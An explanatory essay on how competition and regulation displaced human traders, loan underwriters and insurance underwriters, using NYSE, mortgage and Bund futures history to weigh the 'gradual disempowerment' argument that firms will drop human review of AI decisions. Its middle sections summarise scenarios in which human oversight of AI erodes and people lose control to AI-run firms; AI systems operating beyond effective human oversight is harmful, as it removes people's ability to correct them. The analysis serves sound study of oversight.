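# How competition displaced human traders and underwriters, and what it suggests for human review of AI decisions

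## What specialists, loan officers and insurance underwriters used to decide

Until late in the twentieth century, people made most of the routine decisions in American finance. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange decided when to fill an order for shares and who would take the other side. Loan officers decided whether a family could borrow to buy a house, and insurance underwriters decided whether to cover a driver and at what price. Between the 1990s and the 2020s, computers took over most of this work, although no law required firms to replace people. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from this episode that if a firm voluntarily keeps a person to check a machine's decisions, competition will force the firm to remove that person once the machine is faster, cheaper or better.

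How far the history supports them depends on what those people decided and what displaced them. The stock exchange is the easiest place to start because manual trading lasted so long there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, reports in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) that stocks with a New York listing traded mainly by hand until October 2006.

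### An order for 500 shares, around 1990

To buy 500 shares immediately at the best price available, a customer of a brokerage house places a market order. A limit order names the worst price the customer will accept, and stays open if nobody will trade at that price.

*New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) describes how orders reached the specialist, the exchange member who ran the auction in a stock. Each stock traded at one of seventeen posts on the floor. The specialist stood at the post, surrounded by a "crowd" of floor brokers who carried out customers' orders using their own judgment of timing and price. For a large order, the brokerage telephoned its booth at the edge of the floor, a clerk paged a floor broker, and the broker walked to the post. An order for 500 shares usually went straight to the specialist's screen through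 SuperDot, the exchange's electronic routing network. In 1992 about 75 percent of orders came through SuperDot, but they made up only 28 percent of the shares traded.

The automated systems mostly just displayed information on a screen. A person had to complete the trade, except in a few special cases, such as orders for fewer than 100 shares.

Suppose a specialist quoted a stock at $20.00 bid and $20.25 offered, so that the best available price was $20.00 for a seller and $20.25 for a buyer. The difference is the bid-ask spread. Anyone who bought 500 shares and immediately sold them at those prices would lose $125, which a dealer taking the other side would earn. When a customer's order to buy 500 shares arrived, the specialist could match it with a limit order already waiting at $20.25 or sell from the specialist's own holdings. A broker in the crowd might agree to sell at $20.125 (prices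 then moved in eighths of a dollar), saving the customer $62.50. The specialist could also "stop" the order, which meant guaranteeing $20.25 while trying to find a better price. In 1992, specialists stopped 26 percent of the SuperDot market orders that arrived after the opening, and found a better price for 62 percent of those.

Then a report went back over the network to the brokerage and on to the customer. An average of 28 seconds passed between the order's arrival at the post and the report's departure.

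Rules governed much of what the specialist did in those 28 seconds. The specialist had to expose the order to the crowd and could not trade ahead of a customer at the same price. Other decisions left more room for judgment. Mondo Visione, a publisher on the exchange industry, noted in 2005 that the specialist could have considerable discretion over a stock's opening price each morning. When buyers far outnumbered sellers, or the reverse, the specialist had to take the other side with the firm's own money and judge how much to trade. This dealing was the most visible part of the job, but most of the work was matching buyers with sellers. Keith and Grody, in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, put the specialist's trading as a dealer at under 20 percent of shares.

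### The same order on an electronic book

An electronic order book holds much the same list of waiting orders that the specialist saw on the screen. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes the standard matching rule, price-time priority, under which the best price trades first and the oldest order trades first among those at the same price. If 300 shares are on offer at $20.25 and 400 more at $20.30, the computer fills the customer's order for 500 shares by buying the 300 and then 200 of the 400. Each part trades at the price of the order that was already waiting, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) explains with a similar example in Microsoft shares. Matching orders this way, without a person approving the trade, is called automatic execution.

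When a computer executes the order, nobody asks the crowd whether someone would sell for $20.125. A seller willing to accept that price can post it, and the computer will find it, but a seller who prefers to keep quiet until a buyer appears has no one to tell privately. According to an SEC staff report (1989), customers got speed and more certainty that they could trade at the displayed price, but gave up the chance of a price between the bid and the offer.

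The same report describes a partly automated system on several regional exchanges. On the Midwest Stock Exchange in Chicago, a small order appeared on the specialist's screen for 15 seconds, during which the specialist could offer a better price. If the specialist did nothing, the computer filled the order at the best price quoted on any of the linked markets, with the specialist's own account taking the other side of the trade. About 70 percent of that exchange's trades went through the system.

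### A mortgage application

In lending, a loan officer met the applicant and took down the details, a processor collected proof of income, savings and debts, and an underwriter decided whether to approve the loan. Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms.

The underwriter worked from a rule book, much of which came from outside the bank. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders, but only those that meet their standards (Duke University, 2021). A lender that hoped to sell them a loan had to apply those standards first.

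In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen call the core of the underwriting rulebook "knockout rules". One capped the loan as a share of the home's value. Others capped the monthly payment as a share of income, normally at 28 percent for housing alone and 36 percent with other debts included. The paper opens with the 1990s case of Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The mortgage payment would have taken nearly 45 percent of her income, or roughly $700 a month, while the 28 percent rule allowed about $440.

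Many lenders would have turned her down. But underwriters could decide only the easy files by rule. For a marginal one, they could consider whether a large down payment or a spotless repayment record made up for a low income. When programmers tried to copy this reasoning into software in the early 1990s, they found no fixed sequence of steps. The developers of one system wrote, "The process is intuitive rather than scientific."

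Intuition was limited because mortgage defaults are rare, and a single underwriter seldom saw enough of them to learn which strengths offset which faults. A credit score draws on far more cases. A statistical model computes it from a person's record of borrowing and repaying to predict whether that person will default. Modellers found that scores designed for unsecured loans considerably improved their predictions of mortgage default, whereas the ratio of payment to income, which the old rule book relied on heavily, added little. Beyler got her loan in three days from a lender with an automated system.

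A score leaves out soft information, which is knowledge about an applicant that is hard to record as numbers. A loan officer may know that a builder has no work in January only because of the season, or that a shopkeeper's biggest customer is about to leave town. Such knowledge can lead the officer to approve a good borrower whose financial ratios would otherwise mean rejection. But it is nearly impossible for anyone else to check, and the officer's prejudices could enter the file in the same way.

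### A car insurance application

When a 24-year-old driver with one speeding ticket applies for car insurance, an agent asks about age, address, car, mileage and past accidents, then looks up a premium in the company's rate manual. The agent has little control over the rates, which actuaries (insurance statisticians) calculate. The application then goes to an underwriter at the company, who orders the official driving record and accepts the driver at the quoted rate, moves the driver into a more expensive class, or declines the application.

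Underwriting car insurance for a middle-aged driver with a clean record was close to clerical work. If the driver had a ticket, the underwriter had to judge whether it reflected a lapse or a habit. The agent might have noticed the state of the car, or a teenage son in the house whom the form did not mention. But the agent also earned a commission on the sale, so a sensible underwriter gave more weight to the word of agents whose earlier customers had made few claims.

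Specialists, loan officers and underwriters took this care because of adverse selection, which means that a firm that prices without good information tends to attract the customers or trades that lose it money. If an insurer charges careful and reckless drivers the same premium, a rival that can tell them apart will offer the careful ones a lower premium, and the first insurer will be left with the reckless ones.

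The specialist ran the same risk whenever a broker brought an order from someone who knew more about the company than the market did. Knowing the broker helped here too. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) summarises a model in which specialists deal with the same brokers repeatedly and can later give worse trades to any who have exploited private information. Traders using an anonymous order book can't do this because they don't know which broker placed an order.

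### Four ways to lose the decision

Human decision-makers can be replaced because a law requires it, because a rule favors automation, because a rule that protected them ends, or because rivals win the customers. Competition alone is the cause only in the last case, and the forecast about AI depends on that case.

Dealers on Nasdaq, the market that competed with the New York exchange, were directly ordered to automate small trades. They had done much of their business by telephone, and could choose whether to join a computer system that filled small orders automatically. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported a presidential commission's finding that many of them stopped answering their phones in the crash of October 1987. The dealers' own regulatory association, NASD, then changed its rules with SEC approval. Its *Notice to Members 88-43* (1988) made automatic execution compulsory from June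 30, 1988 for every dealer in Nasdaq's main tier of stocks, on orders of up to 1,000 shares. In the first five months of 1989, the system still handled only 9.2 percent of trades in those stocks and 1.4 percent of the shares.

Some rules let firms keep their people but make it expensive. The main example is Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005. Its trade-through rule prohibits filling an order at a worse price than one displayed on another market. As Hendershott and Moulton explain, the rule protects a market's quotes only if that market offers automatic execution. An exchange could keep trading by hand, but other markets could then ignore its prices.

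Regulation NMS also withdrew a protective rule, meaning one that shelters human decision-making from faster or cheaper rivals without requiring anyone to use it. Under the older trade-through rule, other markets had to respect manual quotes too, even if that meant sending a message to a trading post and waiting a minute or more for a person to respond. Regulation NMS therefore removed a protection for human traders compared with the earlier rules, and favoured machines compared with a market that had no trade-through rule.

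Losing a protection from competition matters only if the protection was keeping customers. The New York exchange's Rule 390 restricted its member firms from trading certain stocks away from an exchange, but the rule does not seem to have been what kept customers in New York. Stocks first listed after April 26, 1979 were exempt, which allows a rough test, although older and newer listings also differ in other ways. According to Hasbrouck and colleagues, in the first half of 1992 the exchange handled 83.2 percent of the volume in the stocks under the rule and 82 percent in the exempt ones.

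Floor members could keep machines they disliked out of the exchange because they owned it, but they could not make investors keep sending orders there. Keith and Grody remark that the person facing automation on the exchange was often a wealthy independent businessperson, quite possibly with a seat on its board. Instinet, an electronic trading network that began in 1969, drew large investors away once Nasdaq dealers started posting narrower spreads on it than they showed the public. Still, competition seldom caused change alone. In *The Regulation of Trading Markets*, Mahoney and Rauterberg write that technology made the move to electronic order books possible and that regulation played an important part in shaping it.

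### Who requires the check, and who still decides

Human review is voluntary when a firm chooses to have a person check decisions, as when a lender has an underwriter reread files that software has already approved. It is mandated when a law or regulator requires it. For example, a statute could entitle every rejected borrower to have a person reconsider the application. Mandated review binds all competitors, so none can save money by dropping it.

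The specialist's handling of each order falls between the two. Exchange rules required it of every specialist. But the exchange, which stood to lose customers, had written those rules and could ask the SEC to approve new ones, so for the exchange the human step was much closer to voluntary.

People can also lose a decision to software without losing their jobs. In *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* (Bentsen, Greene and Kolchin, 2020), Ellen Greene of SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, estimates that by 2020 people had a hand in only about 1 to 2 percent of US share trading. Yet the New York floor still had brokers and designated market makers, who replaced the specialists in 2008 and do most of their quoting by software. Their judgment still mattered at the open and the close, where floor brokers represented about a third of the auctions, compared with about 5 percent of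 trading during the day. When the pandemic shut the floor in March 2020, the exchange kept running, though more orders at the close seem to have gone unfilled.

Mortgage underwriters may have had a similar experience. Chrisman Commentary (2026), a mortgage trade newsletter, reports that software processes the routine files and underwriters spend more of their time on unusual incomes and very large loans. Conversely, if better document-handling software lets one underwriter do the work of five, four people lose their jobs but a human still decides every loan.

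## Three explanations of why human deciders lost ground

Mortgage underwriters who now see mostly unusual files may have found work that software does badly, or they may have only a few years left before the software improves. Which is more likely depends on why they stopped handling routine files. Perhaps competition alone caused the change. Perhaps regulators and government-sponsored companies caused much of it through the rules they wrote. Or perhaps firms automated the easy decisions and kept people on the hard ones because human judgment was still worth using there.

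An invented example helps distinguish these explanations. Two lenders use the same software to approve mortgages. One also pays an underwriter $100 to reread each file the software approves, which prevents an average of $40 in losses per file. That lender is $60 per file worse off than its rival.

### Competition is enough

The fullest statement of this view comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their subject is much larger than the firm. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government a little at a time, without any AI system rebelling, because institutions would stop needing human work. Human oversight inside firms is one step in that argument. As numbered premises, it runs roughly like this:

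1. AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of a firm's resources.
2. A firm that keeps strict human oversight gives up part of that advantage, because reviewers take time, cost money and sometimes overrule a decision that was right.
3. Some of its rivals will be willing to hand over control.
4. Customers and investors will move to the firms with better results.
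5. The gap will be too wide for the firm with strict oversight to make up in some other way.
6. So firms will drop strict oversight, or lose their business to firms that have.

The opening premise and the conclusion are close to the paper's wording, although Kulveit and colleagues hedge the conclusion with "likely" and "potentially". The conclusion requires the steps in between, and the hardest of these to establish is the size of the gap. In the invented example, $60 is 0.03 percent of a $200,000 mortgage, and few borrowers would change lenders for it. But even if customers don't object, shareholders may, because a lender that makes 100,000 such loans a year gives up $6 million.

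The gap may widen for several reasons. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay taxes on wages and follow labor law, which mostly don't apply to software. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for a task once they think software will take it over. A lender that still wanted good reviewers in ten years might then struggle to hire any.

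*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, presents the argument as a story. A financial firm starts using AI trading systems that beat human traders. Nobody there feels a loss of control, because the firm is doing well. Its success encourages competitors to do the same. Later, when corporate boards try to go against their AI systems' advice, share prices plummet because the systems had the better strategy.

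*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds a feedback effect. Once AI-managed businesses set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up, and their staff gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control. Each decision to use more AI looks sensible because it saves time or money. Hendrycks also argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies will have to rely more on AI to stay competitive.

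The law may not prevent companies from dropping human review. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that company directors may rely on subordinates, human or algorithmic, as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence in them. A board whose tax software outperformed its tax specialists could therefore probably stop paying for the human check. On this account, people remain essential to a task, including monitoring, only while they are at least competitive at it. The paper concludes that "the erosion of oversight is just a matter of time."

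Requiring the check by law would change the incentives, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would work for long. The more a required check costs, the more a firm gains by evading it, and a country that enforces the requirement may lose ground to one that doesn't. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that reviewers have little reason to object to anything when they know that the machine usually decides better and that they are likely to lose their jobs if they slow it down. A firm could therefore keep employing reviewers who no longer meaningfully check the machine's decisions.

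The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks competition among AI systems is more likely to produce lasting checks and balances. Mowshowitz replies that this same competition pushes each owner to take people out of the process. Both could be right, since competition might stop any one firm from dominating a market and still lead every firm to remove its human reviewers.

These works rest mainly on economic reasoning and use finance as an illustration. Kulveit and colleagues mention trading only in passing, once as a decision people have already partly delegated and once in a scenario where markets move too fast for people to take part. The trading firm in the 80,000 Hours story is hypothetical, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite no financial case for their claim about oversight.

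Other writers do use finance as evidence, but for different claims. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the crash to show how fast an error can escalate between automated systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer to the question of displacement. It treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the move to high-frequency trading (automated trading that depends on reacting within thousandths of a second or less) had taken years. This is evidence of what can happen after firms automate, but it doesn't establish that competition made them automate.

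If competition was enough to displace human deciders, firms that kept people on routine decisions should have lost customers, profits or investors even where the rules treated human and machine decisions alike. Their losses should have grown as the software improved, however good the reviewers were. This explanation would be weaker if firms had kept paying for real review for many years, in open competition with firms that didn't, and had held their market share.

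### Rules and public bodies did much of the work

People who stress the role of regulation accept that no law ordered firms in general to replace people, but they point out that public bodies set many of the terms on which people and machines competed. A small change in those terms could make human work unprofitable.

One such term is the smallest step by which a share price can move. When prices move in eighths of a dollar, a dealer who buys 500 shares and sells them one step higher earns $62.50. When prices move in cents, the same trade earns $5. A regulator can order the smaller step without mentioning computers. But a person who handles each order by hand will struggle to make a living at $5 a trade, while a computer that handles a million orders may do very well.

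Regulators also decided which markets' quotes other markets had to respect, and whether an exchange based abroad could put its trading screens in local offices. In lending, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac influenced how lenders worked by choosing which mortgages to buy.

Suppose the company buying mortgages from the two invented lenders starts paying $80 more for any loan its own software has approved. A third lender, whose underwriters do everything by hand, could be as cheap and accurate as the software and would still receive $80 less for every loan. Borrowers would leave it for cheaper rivals, and its managers would probably blame the competition. So a firm's loss of customers to an automated rival does not show that competition alone was responsible.

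In *The Essential Role of Regulation in Promoting Equity Market Competition*, Gray argues for regulation on the grounds that markets compete for orders only if brokers can see and trade at each market's prices, which the markets may not arrange by themselves. Gray was writing as exchanges completed the changes that Regulation NMS required, and described US share trading as transformed over the previous two years.

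Some observers saw an effect almost immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trade-Through Rule* (2005) noted that both the New York exchange and Nasdaq had announced mergers with electronic trading systems since the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, and took this as a sign the rule might be working. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* also linked the New York exchange's bid for Archipelago, an electronic rival, to the SEC's decision. This timing is weak evidence, because an exchange that expected to lose orders to electronic markets would have had a reason to buy one even without the rule.

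The commissioners who voted against Regulation NMS thought the rule was unnecessary. Glassman (2005), in *Remarks before the Open Meeting regarding Regulation NMS*, argued that investors could get the same result from fair access to markets, good connections between them, competition, and the duty of best execution, which obliges a broker to seek the best terms reasonably available for a customer. She thought Nasdaq already had all of these. Paul Atkins, who also dissented, told the SEC that the rule would bring government control of competition.

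Glassman's alternative includes a legal duty on brokers and standards for access, so it doesn't support the view that competition alone is enough. The written dissent, which the SEC published, also called for a clearer duty of best execution. Both sides wanted rules, but they disagreed about which ones would help competition.

Atkins now chairs the SEC and still blames Regulation NMS for much of the market's current structure. In a September 2025 speech published by Mondo Visione, he said the original economic analysis did not address how the rule might split trading among too many venues. On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the trade-through rule. According to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), the repeal would be among the largest changes to US share trading in two decades. In the announcement, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules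 611 and 610(e)*, Atkins said he wanted market forces to shape what comes next.

Repealing the rule would not clearly show what effect it had. Trading might stay electronic because the rule had never mattered, or because the specialists had retired and the exchanges had already paid for their computers.

A harder problem for this explanation is that firms help to write the rules. *The Thirty Years War* (Pirrong, 2005) presents Regulation NMS as the latest episode in a long battle over how securities markets should work. If an automated exchange lobbies for a rule because the rule will bring it customers, competition and regulation are no longer separate causes. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to use their money to influence governments and public opinion in favor of doing so.

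Even so, the explanation is testable. If it is right, firms that kept people should have kept their customers while the rules gave human decisions equal standing, then lost them soon after the rules changed. Countries with the same technology but different rules should have automated at different times. The explanation would be hard to defend if most customers had left before the relevant rule changed, or if manual trading and underwriting had disappeared just as quickly where no public body had favored automation.

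### People moved to the cases machines handle badly

*The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) begins with a mistaken forecast from 1964, when a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Levy and Murnane think the committee overlooked how much information processing computers could not do. Computers took over work that follows known rules, which raised the value of what Levy and Murnane call "expert thinking", or solving problems that have no routine solution. Explaining and persuading also became more valuable.

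They cite mortgage underwriting as a job that computers took. People could once make a good living by accepting and rejecting loan applications, they write, but by 2004 computers did almost all of that work. Their argument is therefore little comfort to underwriters, because demand for judgment can rise across the economy while one occupation that used to supply it nearly disappears.

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the MIT economist Autor uses the O-ring model to explain why automating one part of a job can make the rest more valuable. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product is worthless if any step fails, so the chance of success is the chance for each step multiplied together. Suppose machines do nine of ten steps and a person does the other. If each machine step works 90 percent of the time,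 all nine work only about 39 percent of the time, and raising the person's reliability from 90 to 99 percent adds about 3.5 percentage points to the overall success rate. If each machine step works 99 percent of the time, the same improvement adds about 8.2 points.

Autor's main example is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Between 1980 and 2010 the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to about 550,000, and many spent more time selling loans and other services. Autor warns against treating this as typical. A teller who could only count money would have done badly, and an influx of new workers can hold down pay even in jobs that automation has made more productive. Autor and Neil Thompson added in a later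 lecture, summarized by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that the effect on workers depends less on how many of their tasks are automated than on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise.

In the O-ring model, people do a different step from the machines, as the tellers did. A reviewer repeats the machine's step, so the reviewer's work becomes less valuable as the machine improves. If software makes 10 mistakes in every 100 files and a reviewer catches half of them, the reviewer catches five. If the software improves to one mistake in every 100 files, the same reviewer has to read 200 files, on average, to catch one. Autor's reasoning is therefore a better defense of the underwriter who tracks down a self-employed borrower's missing income records than of the one who rereads finished decisions.

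*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) formally models how people and machines might divide problems between them. People in the model differ in how much they know, and each can solve any problem up to that level of difficulty. Before AI, the less knowledgeable do routine work and pass on what they can't solve to the more knowledgeable. Companies have long worked this way. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

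The model then adds AI systems that can work alone and all have the same level of knowledge. If the systems know about as much as the routine workers did, some of those workers move up to handling exceptions. If they know as much as the experts did, some of the experts go back to routine work, and the least knowledgeable people take their questions to AI. So the model supports the claim that people move to the hard cases, but only while the AI systems are fairly basic. It also gives the competition argument some support, because total output is higher when AI can work alone than when firms may use it only as an assistant.

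This result depends on ranking everyone, human or machine, on a single scale of knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead allows people and machines to know different things, so each can solve some problems the other can't. Having one attempt each problem and pass its failures to the other then creates value. A machine that is much better on average may still fail on problems that a person finds easy.

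For the invented lender, this suggests rereading fewer files. Suppose 90 percent of the losses that rereading can prevent are in the tenth of files where the software is least certain. Rereading only those ten of every 100 files costs $1,000 and prevents $3,600 in losses. The lender ends up $26 a file better off than the rival that rereads nothing, instead of $60 a file worse off from rereading every file. The gain depends on the software flagging the right files. If its worst mistakes are in files it rates as certain, the underwriter never sees them.

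People can also set limits on individual decisions instead of making them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) says that trading firms review their risks daily, update their governance every quarter, and use automatic circuit breakers that act within milliseconds. A person has time to do the reviews and updates. The paper also claims that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes, but the support it quotes is a proposal to regulate large high-frequency traders more strictly, which is not evidence of how often crashes happen.

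If this explanation is right, firms that moved people to difficult cases should have done at least as well as firms that removed them, and better than firms that kept people on every case. The fact that people still handle difficult cases would not be enough to confirm the explanation, since a regulator or a large customer may have insisted on them. The explanation would be wrong if fully automated firms got equally good results on those cases, or if the people who handled them mostly made the results worse.

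### Where the explanations disagree

The competition and regulation explanations differ on whether automation would have come without the rules. Glassman thought that investors could get the benefits of Regulation NMS without its trade-through rule. Testing claims like that requires looking at what customers were doing before a rule changed, and at markets that had no such rule. A rule may only have hastened, by, say, ten years, automation that would have happened anyway. In that case, competition explains the outcome and the rule explains its timing.

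Whether human review could have survived also depends on why the firms that kept people were at a disadvantage. If reviewers cost too much, a cheaper or more selective check could have survived. If they were too slow, making them cheaper would not have helped. If firms lost money to adverse selection, even a rich and patient owner would eventually have had to stop using human reviewers. And if a regulator or mortgage buyer imposed the penalty, that body could have removed it.

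Even a machine that decides better than every underwriter may do better still with an underwriter's help. Testing whether human judgment adds value means comparing the machine alone with the machine plus a person who can change its decisions, as studies of human discretion try to do. If the person adds nothing, the only remaining reasons to keep one are outside pressure, habit and a wish to have somebody to hold responsible.

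Finally, finance may not resemble other fields enough for its history to be much of a guide. Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, counts high-frequency traders, quantitative hedge funds and automated investment advisers as real examples, to varying degrees, of AI's effects. Ide and Talamàs say it is unclear whether earlier automation can tell us much about AI, because older software followed explicit rules and AI learns from examples. If people kept the hard cases in finance only because nobody could write rules for them, that is poor evidence that they will keep such cases from AI. But many of the people who lost their work in finance made huge numbers of decisions whose results could be measured in money, and a doctor or a judge could reasonably say that their decisions are different.

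## Bund futures, 1997–98: a London trading floor loses to a German electronic exchange

The market for German bond futures in the 1990s comes close to a test of whether competition alone can displace people. Traders shouting on a London exchange floor competed with an electronic exchange run from Frankfurt that offered almost the same contract, and no regulator told either exchange which method to use. The London floor had about 65 percent of the business at the start of 1997 and none twenty-one months later.

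### One contract, two ways of trading it

Bunds are ten-year German government bonds. A Bund future is a promise to buy or sell a fixed amount of them, DM 250,000 in the 1990s, on a later date at a price agreed today. A pension fund that holds German bonds can sell futures so that, if the bonds fall in value, it gains on the futures roughly what it loses on the bonds. Other traders use the contract to bet on interest rates, which takes little cash because each side puts down a deposit of only 1 to 2 percent (Cantillon and Yin, *Competition between Exchanges*, 2010).

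The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) began trading Bund futures in 1988 by open outcry. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi, 1998) describes how an order was filled. A customer phoned a broker, who wrote a ticket and sent the order to a booth on the floor. A clerk there wrote a second ticket and carried it to a trader in the pit, or passed the order on by hand signal. The trader shouted out the order, other traders answered with signals, and both sides of the deal wrote it down. Unlike in New York, no specialist ran the auction.

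Seventeen German banks founded Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which became Eurex in 1998 after merging with a Swiss exchange. DTB's members typed their orders into terminals, and a central computer matched them by price and time of arrival. People still decided what to buy and sell, as they did on the London floor. DTB had automated only finding someone to trade with and settling on a price.

DTB calculated that the labor needed to trade a Bund future cost two to three times as much in London as on its own exchange. DTB had an interest in a high figure, but an order handled by so many people was bound to cost more.

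### From 65 percent to nothing

DTB's Bund contract started badly in November 1990. The next year its owner banks agreed to act as market makers, standing ready to buy or sell at any time, and DTB's share rose to almost 20 percent. According to *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007), its share then stayed near 30 percent from 1992 to 1996. The electronic exchange gained almost no ground on LIFFE's trading floor in those four years, even though its contract was nearly identical and it charged less per trade for most of that time.

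Hulse (1998) reported in *The end of Liffe as we know it* that in July 1997 LIFFE's board still called open outcry "the fairest and most efficient" system. The table shows how market shares changed. The shares for January and December 1997 and for July and October 1998 come from Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*. The others come from Hulse and from Verity (1998), in *Liffe still losing ground to rival*.

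| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% | |
| December 1997 | about 60% | Both exchanges end a fee war that began in September |
| January 1998 | 43.5% | DTB drops its membership fees and caps a trader's total trading fees at DM 4,500 |
| February 1998 | 39% | |
| March 1998 | about 30% | LIFFE cuts its fee from 42 to 25 pence and announces an electronic system |
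| April 1998 | 19% | DTB offers LIFFE's members a free six-month trial |
| July 1998 | under 5% | |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | |

### How a small saving moved a whole market

Traders want to be where other traders are. A fund selling 500 contracts will get close to the current price if buyers near that price want thousands, but if they want only 200, the fund has to accept less for the rest. Economists say a service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each customer as others join. Each trader who moves to a rival exchange makes the old one slightly less useful and the rival slightly more so. An exchange can therefore hold its position for years against a cheaper competitor, then lose everything in months once enough customers have moved, which is known as tipping. Pirrong quotes a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as saying "At 45 percent you've already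 lost" about an established exchange whose rival keeps growing.

In Pirrong's data, the bid-ask spread differed little between the two exchanges, and on most measures it was slightly narrower in London until April 1998, when LIFFE had already lost four-fifths of the market. Spreads on the floor widened sharply only after most of the customers had left, so the data don't support the idea that better prices on the electronic exchange drew them away.

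Fees explain more of the move to Frankfurt. Judging by spreads, trading a contract in late 1997 cost about 50 cents more in Frankfurt than in London. From January 1998, DTB's fees were 49 cents lower than LIFFE's for small traders and 66 cents lower for those who reached the cap. A small trader roughly broke even by moving, and a large one saved about 16 cents on a contract for DM 250,000 of bonds. Brokers probably saved more, since they needed fewer people to handle an electronic order.

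Spreads leave out how far a large order pushes the price. When Pirrong includes this effect, an order for 100 contracts was about $4 per contract cheaper in London in October 1997. By January it was 50 cents cheaper in Frankfurt for a trader at the fee cap, and by March an order for 200 contracts was $6 per contract cheaper there. These estimates are rough because LIFFE's records of trade sizes were unreliable. Pirrong had to infer the sizes, and thinks the method exaggerates the differences for large orders. But the saving in Frankfurt started small and grew as traders acted on it, as tipping predicts.

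Pirrong also finds that on days with similar volume, a trade moved the price about three and a half times as far on DTB as on LIFFE. The likely reason for the floor's advantage is adverse selection, because traders could see who they were dealing with in the pit but not on a screen. If so, the people in the pit lost the business even though they provided a benefit that the computer didn't, which counts against the view that people keep their work wherever their judgment is still useful.

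Tipping also limits what we can learn about other businesses from the Bund contest. A family gains nothing from using the same lender as everyone else, so a lender whose human underwriters make its loans slightly more expensive might lose only a few customers.

### Who brought the trading to Frankfurt

DTB's fee cut worked because its market was by then nearly as deep as LIFFE's. Pirrong calculates that if DTB's market had still been as thin as in June 1997, all but fairly small orders would have remained cheaper to trade in London even after the cut. Something other than the January 1998 fees must therefore have made DTB's market that deep.

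Pirrong gives much of the credit to the banks that owned DTB and sent it their orders, and doubts that it would have grown large enough to compete without them. German members still accounted for 80.8 percent of its volume in 1997. Eurex's later attempt to enter the American market fits this account. It won only a trivial share when it began trading US Treasury futures, with no comparable group of banks behind it and after the Chicago Board of Trade had just cut its fees. Chicago had its own electronic system by then, however, so Eurex's failure is better evidence of how hard it is to dislodge an established exchange than of whether a floor could have survived.

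Some people in the industry suspected that German banks traded on DTB for political reasons. One told Cantillon and Yin, "German banks had a gun on their heads to trade on DTB." After accounting for where each firm had offices, Cantillon and Yin found no national bias in firms' choice of exchange. But they had data only on which exchanges firms joined, so they could have missed a bank that belonged to both and sent its orders to DTB out of loyalty, as an owner of the exchange.

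The other possible explanation is a change in the law. At first a firm needed an office in Germany to join DTB, just as it needed people in London to trade on LIFFE. France and the Netherlands opened access to DTB in 1994. In January 1996 the European Union's Investment Services Directive took effect, allowing an exchange or trading firm authorized in one member country to operate in all of them. A firm in Milan could now join DTB and trade from its own desk. The directive helped LIFFE much less, because a member still needed somebody in the pit. Sarkar and Tozzi report that 65 of DTB's 171 members traded remotely by November 1997.

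Only an electronic exchange could make much use of the directive, although its terms did not favor computers over people. Whatever their purpose, the old national barriers had in effect protected the trading floor.

In a 2007 paper, Cantillon and Yin traced every firm that belonged to LIFFE or DTB during the 1990s, grouping together those with the same owner. They counted 285 groups that joined DTB without having belonged to either exchange, although about 50 of these joined around its opening, before it traded Bund futures. At most 75 LIFFE groups joined DTB, and nearly all of them kept their London membership. On this evidence, DTB won mainly by bringing in new firms, many of which had previously traded through brokers. Cantillon and Yin concluded that the main driver was wider access to the market, which came from electronic trading and deregulation together.

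Three years later, in an unfinished 2010 draft that replaces the earlier paper, Cantillon and Yin changed their minds about deregulation. They again find that most of DTB's new members were newcomers, but when they simulate what would have happened if the legal barriers had stayed as they were in 1990, DTB's membership is barely lower. Dropping the DM 102,000 admission fee from the start would have had a much larger effect, bringing DTB to half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner.

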